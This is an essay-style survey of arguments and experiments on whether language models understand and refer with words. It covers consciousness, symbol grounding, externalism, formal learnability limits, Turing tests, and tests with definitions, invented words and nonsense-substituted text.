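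Strawson supports the intuition by imagining two machines that ask and answer personal questions, one of them "kind" and the other "heartless". The first machine isn't really kind, however warm its replies, because nobody is there to care about the person it talks to. He suggests we might also say that a machine without experience doesn't really play chess, but this is much less convincing. Kindness depends on why someone does a thing, so a person who gives good advice only to win an inheritance isn't being kind. But a player who is bored and hopes to lose is still playing chess. Understanding resembles chess in this respect, because a soldier can understand an order without caring about it.

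On Strawson's view, having some experience might not be enough for a language model to understand words. He imagines a being that can hear, but sorts circles from squares by letting them fall through holes of different shapes, as a simple machine would. Its hearing has nothing to do with the sorting, so he sees no reason to call the sorting a mental ability. Similarly, if a model had a faint sensation whenever its chips grew warm, that would not turn its use of "salt" into understanding, because the experience would have to be connected with what the model did with words.

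Finally, understanding may not depend on consciousness at all. Functionalists usually think this, and anyone who identifies understanding with an ability can agree. If so, we could find out whether a model understands "salt" without first settling whether it is conscious.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, tries to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two kinds of understanding. Functional understanding is roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks. Lin thinks current models have substantial functional understanding in some areas, because they apply what they have learned to new cases, pick up tasks from the prompt and reason in several steps. They lack what Lin calls human-like, experiential understanding, because they have no body, don't keep learning once they are in use, and have no suitably stable internal state.

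The distinction is useful because people who disagree about whether models "really" understand may agree about what models can do. But Lin's reasons for denying models experiential understanding are better evidence that models are unlike people than that they have no experiences. People with severe amnesia can no longer form lasting memories of what happens to them, yet they are conscious. Block's Martians might be conscious too, although their minds would be very unlike ours.

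*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that a model whose weights no longer change is not conscious. If the argument is right, Strawson would have to conclude that such a model understands nothing, but a functionalist could accept the argument and still say that the model understands a great deal.

### "I feel toothache"

Machines can also talk about their own experiences. In *Can Machines Think?* (1952), a reply to Turing, Wolfe Mays imagined a machine that said "I feel toothache", "I enjoy strawberries and cream" or "I hate Mr. X". He wrote that we would not attach the same significance to these statements as to a person's, because they stand for "a privacy of experience" that we refuse to attribute to machines. He thought we might suppose that the machine had a gramophone record inside.

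Mays rejects Turing's warning that anyone who demands more than good behaviour as evidence of a mind will end up doubting other people's minds. He argues that I may know my own feelings directly and still know yours indirectly. He also points out that a sonnet doesn't prove that its author felt anything, since something other than feelings may have caused it. He is right about this, but some of his confidence comes from a dictionary that contrasts machines with beings that have life, consciousness and will. If "machine" means something without consciousness, no machine is conscious, but we don't know whether a language model is a machine in that sense.

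We have good reason to give a person's report of pain more weight than a machine's. People have teeth and nerves, and most of them learned to talk about pain while they were in pain, like the child Ayer imagined growing up among automata. A language model learned from an enormous number of sentences in which people described their pains. It could produce "I feel toothache" in the right places whether or not it felt anything, so the sentence is very weak evidence that it feels anything.

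Mays's gramophone record lacks sincerity, feelings and any grasp of the word "toothache", but these don't always go together. An actress who says "I have toothache" on stage understands the line, though she isn't sincerely reporting a pain. A patient who lies to get painkillers must also know what "toothache" means, or he could not choose the lie. If we suspect a machine of insincerity, we are already assuming that it understands the word. If we think it feels nothing, we have a good reason to call its statement "I have toothache" false, but people often understand false statements.

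The doubt about whether the machine grasps the word is harder to dismiss. Some people are born unable to feel pain. They can learn that toothache keeps people awake, that decay often causes it and that a dentist can usually stop it, and they can use the word correctly in almost any conversation without knowing what toothache is like. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a similar case in 1982. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning all the physical facts about colour. She already knows that ripe tomatoes are red, but when she first sees one, she seems to learn something about red that her books could not teach her.

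A machine with no experiences would understand "toothache" no better than a person who has never felt pain, and arguably less well, since that person has had other unpleasant sensations to compare pain with. The machine might still understand a good part of the word's meaning. Mays's examples, "feel", "enjoy" and "hate", are among the words for which a lack of experience matters most. Someone who had never felt anything would miss much less of the meaning of "dentist", and perhaps none of the meaning of "Thursday".

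## Can a system's words be about the world if it learned from text?

Even a person who cannot feel pain has seen teeth and sat in a dentist's chair, but a language model trained only on text has had no contact with teeth or dentists except through what people have written about them. Whether or not the model experiences anything, this raises the question of whether its word "tooth" can be about teeth. People can talk about things they have never encountered, such as Napoleon and quarks, so philosophers ask what connects anybody's words with the things they are about. They call this connection *grounding*. If a system's symbols are grounded, their meaning doesn't depend on an outside interpreter.

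### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean something in their own right, and not only to the people who read them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his best-known example, in which a system that knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. As with the Estonian dictionary written in Estonian, every definition leads only to more words, in an endless "merry-go-round" of symbols. Harnad named this the *symbol grounding problem*, though Ayer had already raised it in 1947 when he demanded a link to actual situations.

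A good codebreaker might work out some of the dictionary's words by comparing it with a language and a world she already knew. If she found seven words whose definitions led from one to the next in a circle, she might guess that they were the days of the week. Harnad's learner can't do this because it has nothing to compare the dictionary with.

Searle asked whether a machine could understand Chinese, and Harnad asked the narrower question of whether its symbols could mean anything by themselves. He was writing about programs that apply rules to symbols, and he hoped to give those symbols meaning of their own by combining such programs with neural networks.

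In older programs, a programmer supplied any connection between words and things. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, moved virtual blocks in response to typed English, and its word "block" was linked to those objects because Winograd had programmed the link. Nobody writes such links into a language model. As it learns to predict text, it develops similar vectors for words that occur in similar contexts, so "salt" probably ends up close to "pepper". The vectors are therefore less arbitrary than SHRDLU's symbols. But closeness between two vectors is still a relation between words, and Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that language models face a new version of Harnad's problem, the "vector grounding problem".

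Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. In their example, which van Duijn and colleagues summarise, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It can make small talk, but when the other islander asks for help against a bear, it doesn't know what to say, because it has never had access to the things the words refer to.

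The bear example is a poor test of today's models because they can give sensible advice about bears. The octopus learned from only two people's messages, whereas a language model trains on a vast number of descriptions of bears and of people escaping from them. The problem of finding a coconut, which Piantadosi and Hill (2022) describe in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, is harder to solve with more text. The octopus couldn't tell which object was a coconut, however well it used the word. Reading that coconuts are brown and hairy would help only if it could connect "brown" or "hairy" with something it saw or touched.

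### The robot reply

An obvious remedy is to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are causally connected to the things the robot sees and handles. Searle considered this proposal in 1980 and called it the robot reply.

Searle answered that adding connections with the outside world already means admitting that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He also imagined himself inside the robot, doing the computer's work. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and he still only matches shapes and learns no Chinese.

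The first answer is right, but someone who thinks meaning comes from causal connections can accept it. The second answer shows that the man doesn't know what the symbols are about. But the connections run from the camera through the man to the arms, so any meaning they give the symbols is a meaning for the whole robot, much as in the systems reply.

Many current models learn from images and sound as well as text. A typical vision-language model trains on captioned pictures and learns to give a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" similar vectors. Searle could run this model by hand too, and to him the photograph would be just a long list of numbers. But those numbers record the brightness of each pixel, which depends on the light that a particular dog reflected and would have been different if the dog had moved, whereas people decided by convention which Chinese character would stand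 for dogs.

A model that only receives photographs still can't walk round the dog or find out what happens if it throws a stick. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems that come closer to the robot in the robot reply, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. These systems train on images, words, the positions of the robot's joints and records of its movements together, so perception, action and success shape the same network. The robot reply is plausible for such systems. But if a finished language model is attached to a robot only to turn spoken requests into commands for a separate controller, the language model has learned nothing from the robot's movements.

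### Meaning as a word's role

Piantadosi and Hill doubt that the octopus's lack of contact with coconuts matters so much. They deny that reference generally determines meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", though no such instrument exists, and "perpetual motion machine", though such a machine is impossible.

Their best example is "postage stamp". Most stamps are small pieces of printed paper, but a country might issue glass stamps, stamps bigger than a house or stamps that existed only online. People would recognise all of these as stamps without having considered them in advance, because they know that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. On this view, which philosophers call *conceptual role theory*, the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery.

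If so, a model can learn much of a word's meaning from text, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces them. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and accept that the octopus lacks another part of the role of "coconut", namely what coconuts look like.

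The stamp example shows that nobody learns the word by memorising a list of stamps, but not that the word would keep its meaning if nothing in the whole network of concepts were connected to the world. Letters and payment are linked in turn to paper and coins, and a network of this kind may fit more than one world, just as the same books would fit our world and its mirror image.

Still, a system that already knew the relations might need very little else. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick with GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020. They gave it a grid made of text characters and a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north". It could then use direction words that weren't among the examples, even when they rotated the whole grid, but it failed when they scrambled which word went with which direction. Apparently the model had learned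 from text how the directions relate to each other, so a few examples were enough to attach all of them to a new grid. The grid was also text, so this didn't connect "north" with the North Pole. But it suggests that a model with a camera wouldn't have to learn each word from scratch.

### Meaning as history

Externalists think that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because neither it nor its trail has any connection with him.

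*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) adapts the example to words. Some ants at a picnic leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

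Luke's only information about Peano comes from one false sentence he read. If "Peano" in his message referred to whoever fitted his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen say it refers to Peano because Luke picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but "beech" still refers to beeches when they use it, so one who points at an elm and says "That's a beech" is wrong.

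Putnam made the same point about water. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is made of XYZ instead of H<sub>2</sub>O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have held the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they would have been talking about different liquids. Conceptual role theory has trouble with this case. Piantadosi and Hill say that people revised what "water" referred to when they discovered that it was H<sub>2</sub>O. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that kind of suggestion by saying that the word had referred to H<sub>2</sub>O all along. They seem to be right, because otherwise chemists would have changed what the word referred to instead of discovering something about water.

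Mandelkern and Linzen argue that if a language model trains on the sentence Luke read and later produces it, the model's word "Peano" may refer to Peano, as Luke's does. The training text is more than a collection of shapes, because people wrote it in words with long histories of use. Those histories can settle what the words refer to even if the model has no access to them. On this view, whether the model's word refers depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name, as Luke does and the ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen think the model seems more like Luke, but they don't claim to have proved that its words refer.

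They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and lets him answer through his brainwaves. If Izzy somehow learned to send sensible messages, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. This makes it hard to maintain that a lack of sensory contact with the world is enough to rule out reference. The example doesn't show that a machine could refer, though, because Izzy has a human brain and presumably has experiences.

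Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history cannot by itself explain what the word refers to. Every sample of water that people have named or drunk contained oxygen, because water is H<sub>2</sub>O. The word's history therefore leads back to oxygen as well as to water, and something else has to explain why "water" doesn't mean oxygen. Ostertag also points out that Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, required more than a causal chain. In Kripke's account, a person who learns a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from.

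The oxygen problem is about how "water" first got its reference. People's interests and intentions may have settled that long before language models existed, in which case models need only inherit the result. Kripke's requirement is a bigger obstacle because it applies each time somebody passes a word on. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may take some intention of this kind, but they suggest it could be very slight. A small child can use a name successfully without any idea of a linguistic community. They leave open whether a language model can have even such a minimal intention.

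A name's history may also lead back to more than one thing. "Paris" has one history that goes back to the French capital and another that goes back to a town in Texas, and language models usually distinguish the two. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that a chain of use can explain how a word connects to its referents, but not how a model picks out the right one in a given conversation. To explain that, we need to know how the model's internal states respond to the context.

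If externalists are right, referring requires little of a speaker, so it is weak evidence of understanding. Even the reader who can only pronounce a recipe utters a word that refers to salt. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer to anything, and set aside whether the model itself refers.

### Meaning as function

Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that a state inside a model is about something only if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes. And evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but trees didn't evolve them to record it, so the rings don't represent age in this sense.

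A model trained on text can meet the first condition because the people who wrote the text live in the world. When there is a drought, they write about dry wells and failed harvests. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a predictor of text into a useful chatbot. If trainers reward accurate answers, they select internal states that help the model answer accurately, and accuracy depends on how things are in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may also learn to track the state of the board.

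Their account also explains how a machine could be mistaken. Strawson claimed that a robot without experiences couldn't be wrong about a purple pyramid, because its states weren't about pyramids. But suppose training selected one of the robot's states because it guided the robot's arm to pyramids. If a purple box sets off the same state, the robot has mistakenly represented the box as a pyramid.

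A weakness of the argument from fine-tuning is that trainers can reward only what they believe to be accurate. If most of them thought people could see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, they would reward a model for saying so. The model's states might then have the function of tracking trainers' beliefs, which are often but not always true. The problem is smaller when success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when a program has to run without crashing or a robot has to pick up a cup.

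On this account, whether a model's states are about the world depends on which information helped it succeed during training. The model needs neither images nor a body, and having them isn't enough. A model trained on photographs might learn only patterns among pixels. By the same standard, very simple devices may also have states about the world. Engineers choose the sensor in a thermostat because it responds to temperature, so the sensor's state would seem to be about temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière can more easily accept this because they don't think having states about the world makes something conscious or able to understand language.

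### Borrowed meaning

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) think all these theories give language models too much credit. In their view, models get round the symbol grounding problem rather than solving it. People connected words with the world by seeing and handling things, and by holding each other responsible for what they said. A model uses the patterns this left in their writing. It learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" without learning that this is true. If those patterns lead it to put the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it has no independent access to Paris that would reveal the mistake.

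Floridi and colleagues allow that some states inside a model might track features of the world, but say that any such connection belongs to the people who wrote the text, because "inheritance is not possession". This is a strange principle, since someone who inherits a house does possess it. Externalists think people inherit reference all the time. Floridi and colleagues themselves say that reading reliable documents is one way a writer can be connected with Paris. If reading can connect a person who has never been to France with Paris, they need to explain why it can't do the same for a model.

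Floridi and colleagues would answer that the person has other experience to build on. She has seen streets and rivers, even if she hasn't seen the Seine, which distinguishes her from a model trained only on text. But they also deny that cameras or robot bodies provide grounding, because such systems process digital representations instead of experiencing the world. A camera turns light into numbers just as a retina turns it into nerve impulses, so processing a representation can't be the difference. Conscious experience might be the difference, but then their argument depends on the disputed claim that nothing can be about the world without it.

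Floridi and colleagues treat whatever a model gets from its tools as more human content. That is true of most web pages, but less convincing for a system that acts. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file and then gets an error when it tries to open it. A programmer chose the words of the error message, but nobody had written that this file was missing. The computer produced the message because the file was gone. Such feedback usually reaches the model only as text during the task, and changes its weights only if developers later use the record for training. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether such actions change how a model represents what its words are about.

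### What a perfect learner could get from text

Bender and Koller also asked whether a system that never saw a program run could learn what computer code does by reading enough of it. Critics pointed out that programmers often include tests in their code. After setting x to 3, a programmer may add a line asserting that x equals 3, and such assertions are usually true. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a perfect learner could infer from such assertions.

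In their model, an expression has a value in each context where it makes sense. The learner can pick two expressions and a context, and ask whether the expressions have the same value there. The answer is always correct, and the learner can ask as many questions as it likes, as long as it eventually stops. To *emulate* a language, the learner has to turn every expression into a representation, such as a number. A second procedure then receives the representations of two expressions and a context in which both make sense, and has to determine whether their values are the same without asking any questions. The learner doesn't know in advance which language from a given class it has been given, so the same two procedures have to work for all of them without error.

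This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it makes sense. In a language of sums such as 2+2, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, starting with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and asks of each whether it has the same value as 2+2. The first "yes" comes at the fifth string, 4, so the learner represents 2+2 by the number 5. It also represents 3+1 by 5, and 3+2 by 6. The second procedure only has to check whether two of these numbers are equal. The search always ends, because the learner eventually reaches the expression it started with.

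The learner has found out which expressions share a meaning, but it still doesn't know what any of them stands for. Suppose that 4, 2+2 and 3+1 all named Paris, and that the expressions for each other number named a different thing. The learner would get the same answers and produce the same representations.

Emulation can fail when the value of an expression depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number, M, which is either infinity or a whole number from zero up. The programs in each language contain a function, leq(), that returns True if n, a number written in the program, is less than M, and False otherwise. The learner has to represent leq() and True so that the second procedure can tell, for any n, whether they have the same value.

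Suppose that M is infinite, and that the learner asks about n = 3, n = 10 and n = 500 before it stops. Each time it hears that leq() and True have the same value. It would have heard the same if M had been 501:

| n | Value of leq() if M is infinite | Value of leq() if M is 501 | Did the learner ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | True | True | yes |
| 10 | True | True | yes |
| 500 | True | True | yes |
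| 501 | True | False | no |

Since the answers are the same in both cases, the learner produces the same representations. The second procedure therefore gives the same result for n = 501 in both cases, and that result must be wrong in one of them. If the learner had asked about larger numbers, the same problem would have arisen at a still larger number.

The proof depends on the possibility that M is infinite. If the learner knew that M was finite, it could find M by asking about 0, 1, 2 and so on until it heard the first "no". And if no program ever contained an n above 1,000, the learner could find out all it needed in at most ten questions by halving the range of possibilities each time. A person who had spent her life looking at and touching things would also fail the original task if she could only ask these questions and nobody told her M. The theorem is therefore about what a finite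 number of answers can settle. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold, since words such as "it" also change their reference with the context.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, use a less demanding standard. They ask how often any system could recover what a speaker meant from an utterance alone. Their starting point is an equation from information theory:

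H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

M is the meaning the speaker intends, U is the utterance and C is the context. The left side is the average uncertainty about the meaning once you know the utterance. The first term on the right is the uncertainty, usually small, that would remain even if you also knew the context. The second is the uncertainty that only the context can remove. In Mandarin, for example, a speaker can leave out the pronoun in "Do you have chewing gum?" If the sentence was equally likely to be about "you" or "she", nobody who had only the words could be right more than half the time, however much Mandarin they had read.

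Cheng and Cotterell tested this on 904,996 short subtitles from Chinese television, about a fifth of which left out a pronoun. They calculated that no system could identify the intended pronoun in more than about 94% of the subtitles. A simple method, which copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", got 85% right. Six models with up to 14 billion weights, including three also trained on images, did hardly any better.

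But the models received each subtitle by itself, and a native speaker who read it that way would have faced the same limit. The models might have needed a picture of the people at the table, but they might equally have needed the previous line of dialogue, which is also text. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, so their limit applies to any listener who hears a sentence without its context, however that listener learned the language. A chatbot usually has the earlier conversation, though it may know nothing about who is sitting at the table.

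## What can be learned from a model's answers?

People usually judge whether a model understands words by asking it questions. A long conversation can rule out the possibility that the model is looking up its replies in a stored table, but it reveals much less about which other method the model uses. Researchers have therefore looked for questions that a model would probably get wrong if it processed words without understanding them.

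### The imitation game, played for real

Machines now pass Turing's imitation game. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then tried to pick the person. The players were 126 students in San Diego and 158 people recruited online, and they completed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Some games used ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, to check that the judges could spot a weak opponent. In others, the language model was prompted to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

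The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

| System | Students | Online players | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, in character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, in character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 17% | 25% | 21% |

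Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new players and fifteen-minute games. Judges chose GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a smaller test in Finnish that also ended in a pass by the standard its researchers had set beforehand. In their final verdicts, the judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. But with only 36 games, judges who were a good deal better than chance could easily have got that result.

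Passing the Turing test is a real achievement, because the machine had to seem more human than a person who was also trying to seem human. But passing is poor evidence of understanding. Telling GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person doubled its win rate, though it presumably did not improve the model's grasp of English. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program that looks for key words, even though GPT-4o can summarise a contract.

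The judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so they weren't mainly testing understanding. They tended to be right when they chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something. Some picked ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Turing's examiner, who pressed the machine on why "a winter's day" wouldn't do, asked harder questions than most of these judges.

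### Questions with one right answer

Hector Levesque, who invented the summation room, proposed in 2011 replacing the conversation with questions that have a single right answer. He named them Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If we change "big" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Since only one word changes, a program seemed to need some knowledge of trophies and suitcases to get both right.

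By about 2020, language models were answering roughly nine in ten of the original questions correctly, and the test no longer separated good systems from better ones. The few hundred questions were also on the web, where models could train on them. Some schemas are easier than they look. To work out what "it" refers to in "The racing car overtook the bus because it was going so fast", a program only needs to associate racing cars with "fast".

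### Defining a concept and using it

An examiner who asks a student a few questions about haikus assumes that people make mistakes consistently. A student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so a few questions will expose it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what we can learn from such exams if machines make mistakes in other ways.

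Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that assigns 1 to everything the interpretation counts as valid, such as a correct definition or a real haiku, and 0 to everything else. The correct interpretation is *c*, and *H* is the set of interpretations that people hold. A set of questions is a *keystone* if *c* is the only member of *H* that gets all of them right, and no smaller set would do. If people's only mistakes about haikus concerned syllables, a few questions about syllables would be a keystone. A machine that counted syllables perfectly but rejected every haiku about trains would also pass, because its interpretation isn't in *H* and the questions only rule out mistakes that people make. Mancoridis and colleagues call passing a keystone without the correct interpretation *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly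 built.

Most of their tests used a definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They then asked them to judge whether examples fitted a concept, to produce examples of their own, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

One item was about the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, as in lines ending "night", "sea", "light" and "free". GPT-4o explained the scheme clearly, but when it had to produce text that followed it, it supplied words that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked about the result, it seemed to recognise that the words didn't rhyme.

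The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% of the time when editing one. They were also wrong about 27% of the time when judging examples, which is a poor result. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.55, which sounds worse because 1 on their scale means no better than tossing a coin.

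The researchers also tested whether models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later had to classify it. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini in under 2%. In a related test, Claude 3.5 wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they were third cousins. When it had to grade that answer, it marked it wrong.

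People, too, sometimes define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their questions to people. They looked through the models' failures and judged that nobody who understood the concepts would make such mistakes. That is probably true of the rhymes. But Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) write in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* that nearly all the adults tested could say what makes a number even, yet often took numbers like 798 to be odd. The adults also agreed that every three-sided polygon is a triangle, but when they had to pick the triangles from a set of pictures, they left out those with three unequal sides, and some insisted that these weren't really triangles.

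So a correct definition of "even" or "triangle" isn't a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues could answer that human slips follow a pattern. People misjudge 798, which begins with two odd digits, and lopsided triangles, which don't look like the ones in schoolbooks. The models' slips may follow patterns too, though perhaps unfamiliar ones. To find out whether those slips are inhuman, somebody would have to ask people the same questions and compare the mistakes.

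The rhyme is also a strange case of failing to understand, because GPT-4o could tell afterwards that the words didn't rhyme, so it apparently had the information it needed. People do something similar when they write "their" for "there" and notice it on rereading. Such slips don't explain the mistakes in judging examples, where the model had nothing to compose. Letting a model reason in writing before it answered didn't help much either. DeepSeek-R1, which does this, contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 but failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for V3.

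All seven models in the main test date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so these rates don't measure how often models fail now. Running the same questions again wouldn't reliably measure this, because Mancoridis and colleagues published them and newer models may have trained on them.

### Words that nobody has used before

An invented word has no past uses for a model to memorise. In 1903 the schoolmaster Andrew Ingraham pointed out that English speakers can learn something from "The gostak distims the doshes". They can tell that doshes can be counted and that a gostak can distim them. The sentence inspired *The Gostak* (2001), a computer game written largely in invented words, in which players type commands and read what happens.

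Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas let a language model play the game. The model first typed "Inspect glauds" and then "Look glauds", and both times the game replied: "That's not a dape I recognise." "Vorl glauds" worked, and the game prompted the model to specify which of five glauds it meant. When a gitch "tunked" the player, the model tried to hit back but misspelled the verb as "tunik", and the game rejected the command. After ten minutes the model defined "dape" as a recognised or valid command, which is almost certainly right. It defined "gomb" only as some action on an object, possibly "engage" or "attempt".

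Players have compiled dictionaries of the game's words, and these may be in the training data. But without access to the web, models couldn't translate the words until they had played. The model could draw on a great deal of training text about other text games, just as human players draw on their experience. The game suits the view that a word's meaning is its role, since a glaud is only what a player can do with it in the game. For the same reason, the game can't show whether a model could connect a new word with something outside a text.

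In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested models with instructions whose meaning conflicted with familiar patterns of words. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others, and many people now use it for the view that a model only strings words together according to which ones usually occur near each other. Zimmerman and colleagues described the rules of fictional languages in ordinary English, gave no examples, and chose rules whose correct results look very different from normal text.

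One such test might use a prompt that mentions "salt" ten times while explaining that the speakers of some language never use the word. A system that only continued familiar patterns would tend to write "salt" because the prompt repeats it so often, while a system that used the explanation would avoid it.

They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two versions of Qwen, one of which reasoned in writing before answering. Each model produced 50 outputs for each rule, and almost every rule came in three wordings. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and most models followed most of the rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly, but other outputs were far off.

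Zimmerman and colleagues claim only to have shown that models can use something more abstract than which words tend to appear together, and they say this isn't evidence of understanding equivalent to a person's. That limit is sensible, because an ordinary computer also follows new instructions perfectly without understanding them. However, somebody has to write those instructions in a programming language, while these models were given English prose. Working out the rule from the prose is a good part of what we usually mean by understanding an instruction, at least if understanding is an ability.

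### Sentences without their content words

In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) used a program to replace the nouns, verbs and other content words in real texts with random nonsense. The program used the same nonsense word each time the original word came up. It kept the punctuation, numerals, endings such as -ed, and small words such as "the" and "with". "Jabberwockified" refers to Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky".

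One passage, partly in nonsense words, begins "In the Staught Splunk" and goes on to say what happens "if a strith phlaint lyss with sprarb phlaint". A patient reader can work out that the Staught Splunk is probably a place, that there are two kinds of phlaint, strith and sprarb, and, from later in the passage, that something happens to the strith kind when the two lyss. Most readers would get no further, but Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the clause as "If a state law conflicts with federal law", which is exactly what the original said. The original then gave an example about the labels on hearing aids, which Gemini changed to cigarette packets.

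The mistake suggests that Gemini was not reciting the passage. Gemini might have been trained on it, since it came from the supplementary materials of a published paper, but a model that was reciting it would have mentioned hearing aids. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas never saw any model do so. McCarthy argued that a long enough text has only one sensible reading. This passage had at least two, although a code that replaces whole words is much harder to break than one that replaces letters.

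To exclude memory altogether, they used a sports report on the day it appeared. It was about an American football player who had changed teams after an unusually good season:

| Original | Nonsense version | Gemini's translation |
|---|---|---|
| a career year | a fegg weash | a great season |
| 88 receptions for 884 yards | 88 plonges for 884 spelchs | 88 receptions for 884 yards |
| relative mediocrity | plulk scrowth | steady growth |
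| underpaid on his old contract | phrisped on his scybe thwique | put on waivers |

Gemini probably identified the sport from the numbers, and could then use what it had learned about seasons, contracts and money. It's hard to see how a system could do this by knowing only which words occur together, since Gemini had never seen most of the words in the article. It recovered what kind of article it was and most of the facts, but the last two rows show that it reversed the writer's point. The reporter was warning readers not to forget the player's seven mediocre years, but the translation made those years a reason to think well of him.

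Lupyan and Yang measured this on a larger scale. GPT-5.1 translated 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction, and they used another neural network to score how similar each translation was to the original, where 1 means identical. The translations averaged 0.59, compared with 0.43 when the researchers scored them against a randomly chosen passage of the same kind, so the gain was real but moderate. Mid-range scores are also hard to interpret, because a translation that gets the gist right and the details wrong can score the same as one that does the reverse.

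The highest score, 0.99, went to a passage from *Great Expectations*, which was certainly in GPT-5.1's training data. But unfamiliar texts could score well too. An unpublished student essay scored 0.92, while a Wikipedia passage on the same topic scored 0.54. Across nine such pairs, familiar texts averaged 0.69 and new ones 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More surprisingly, familiarity made no difference on average when every content word was replaced with "BLANK".

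Nearly everyone who understands English would fail this test. In the one experiment with people that Lupyan and Yang describe, adults heard or read a 600-word children's story full of nonsense words. Afterwards, 38% chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which stood for "cricket". None of those who hadn't heard or read the story chose it. So people can work out a few meanings this way, but good models can work out far more. Base models, which have had only the first stage of training, in predicting text, couldn't do it at all, and only models that reason before answering did it well.

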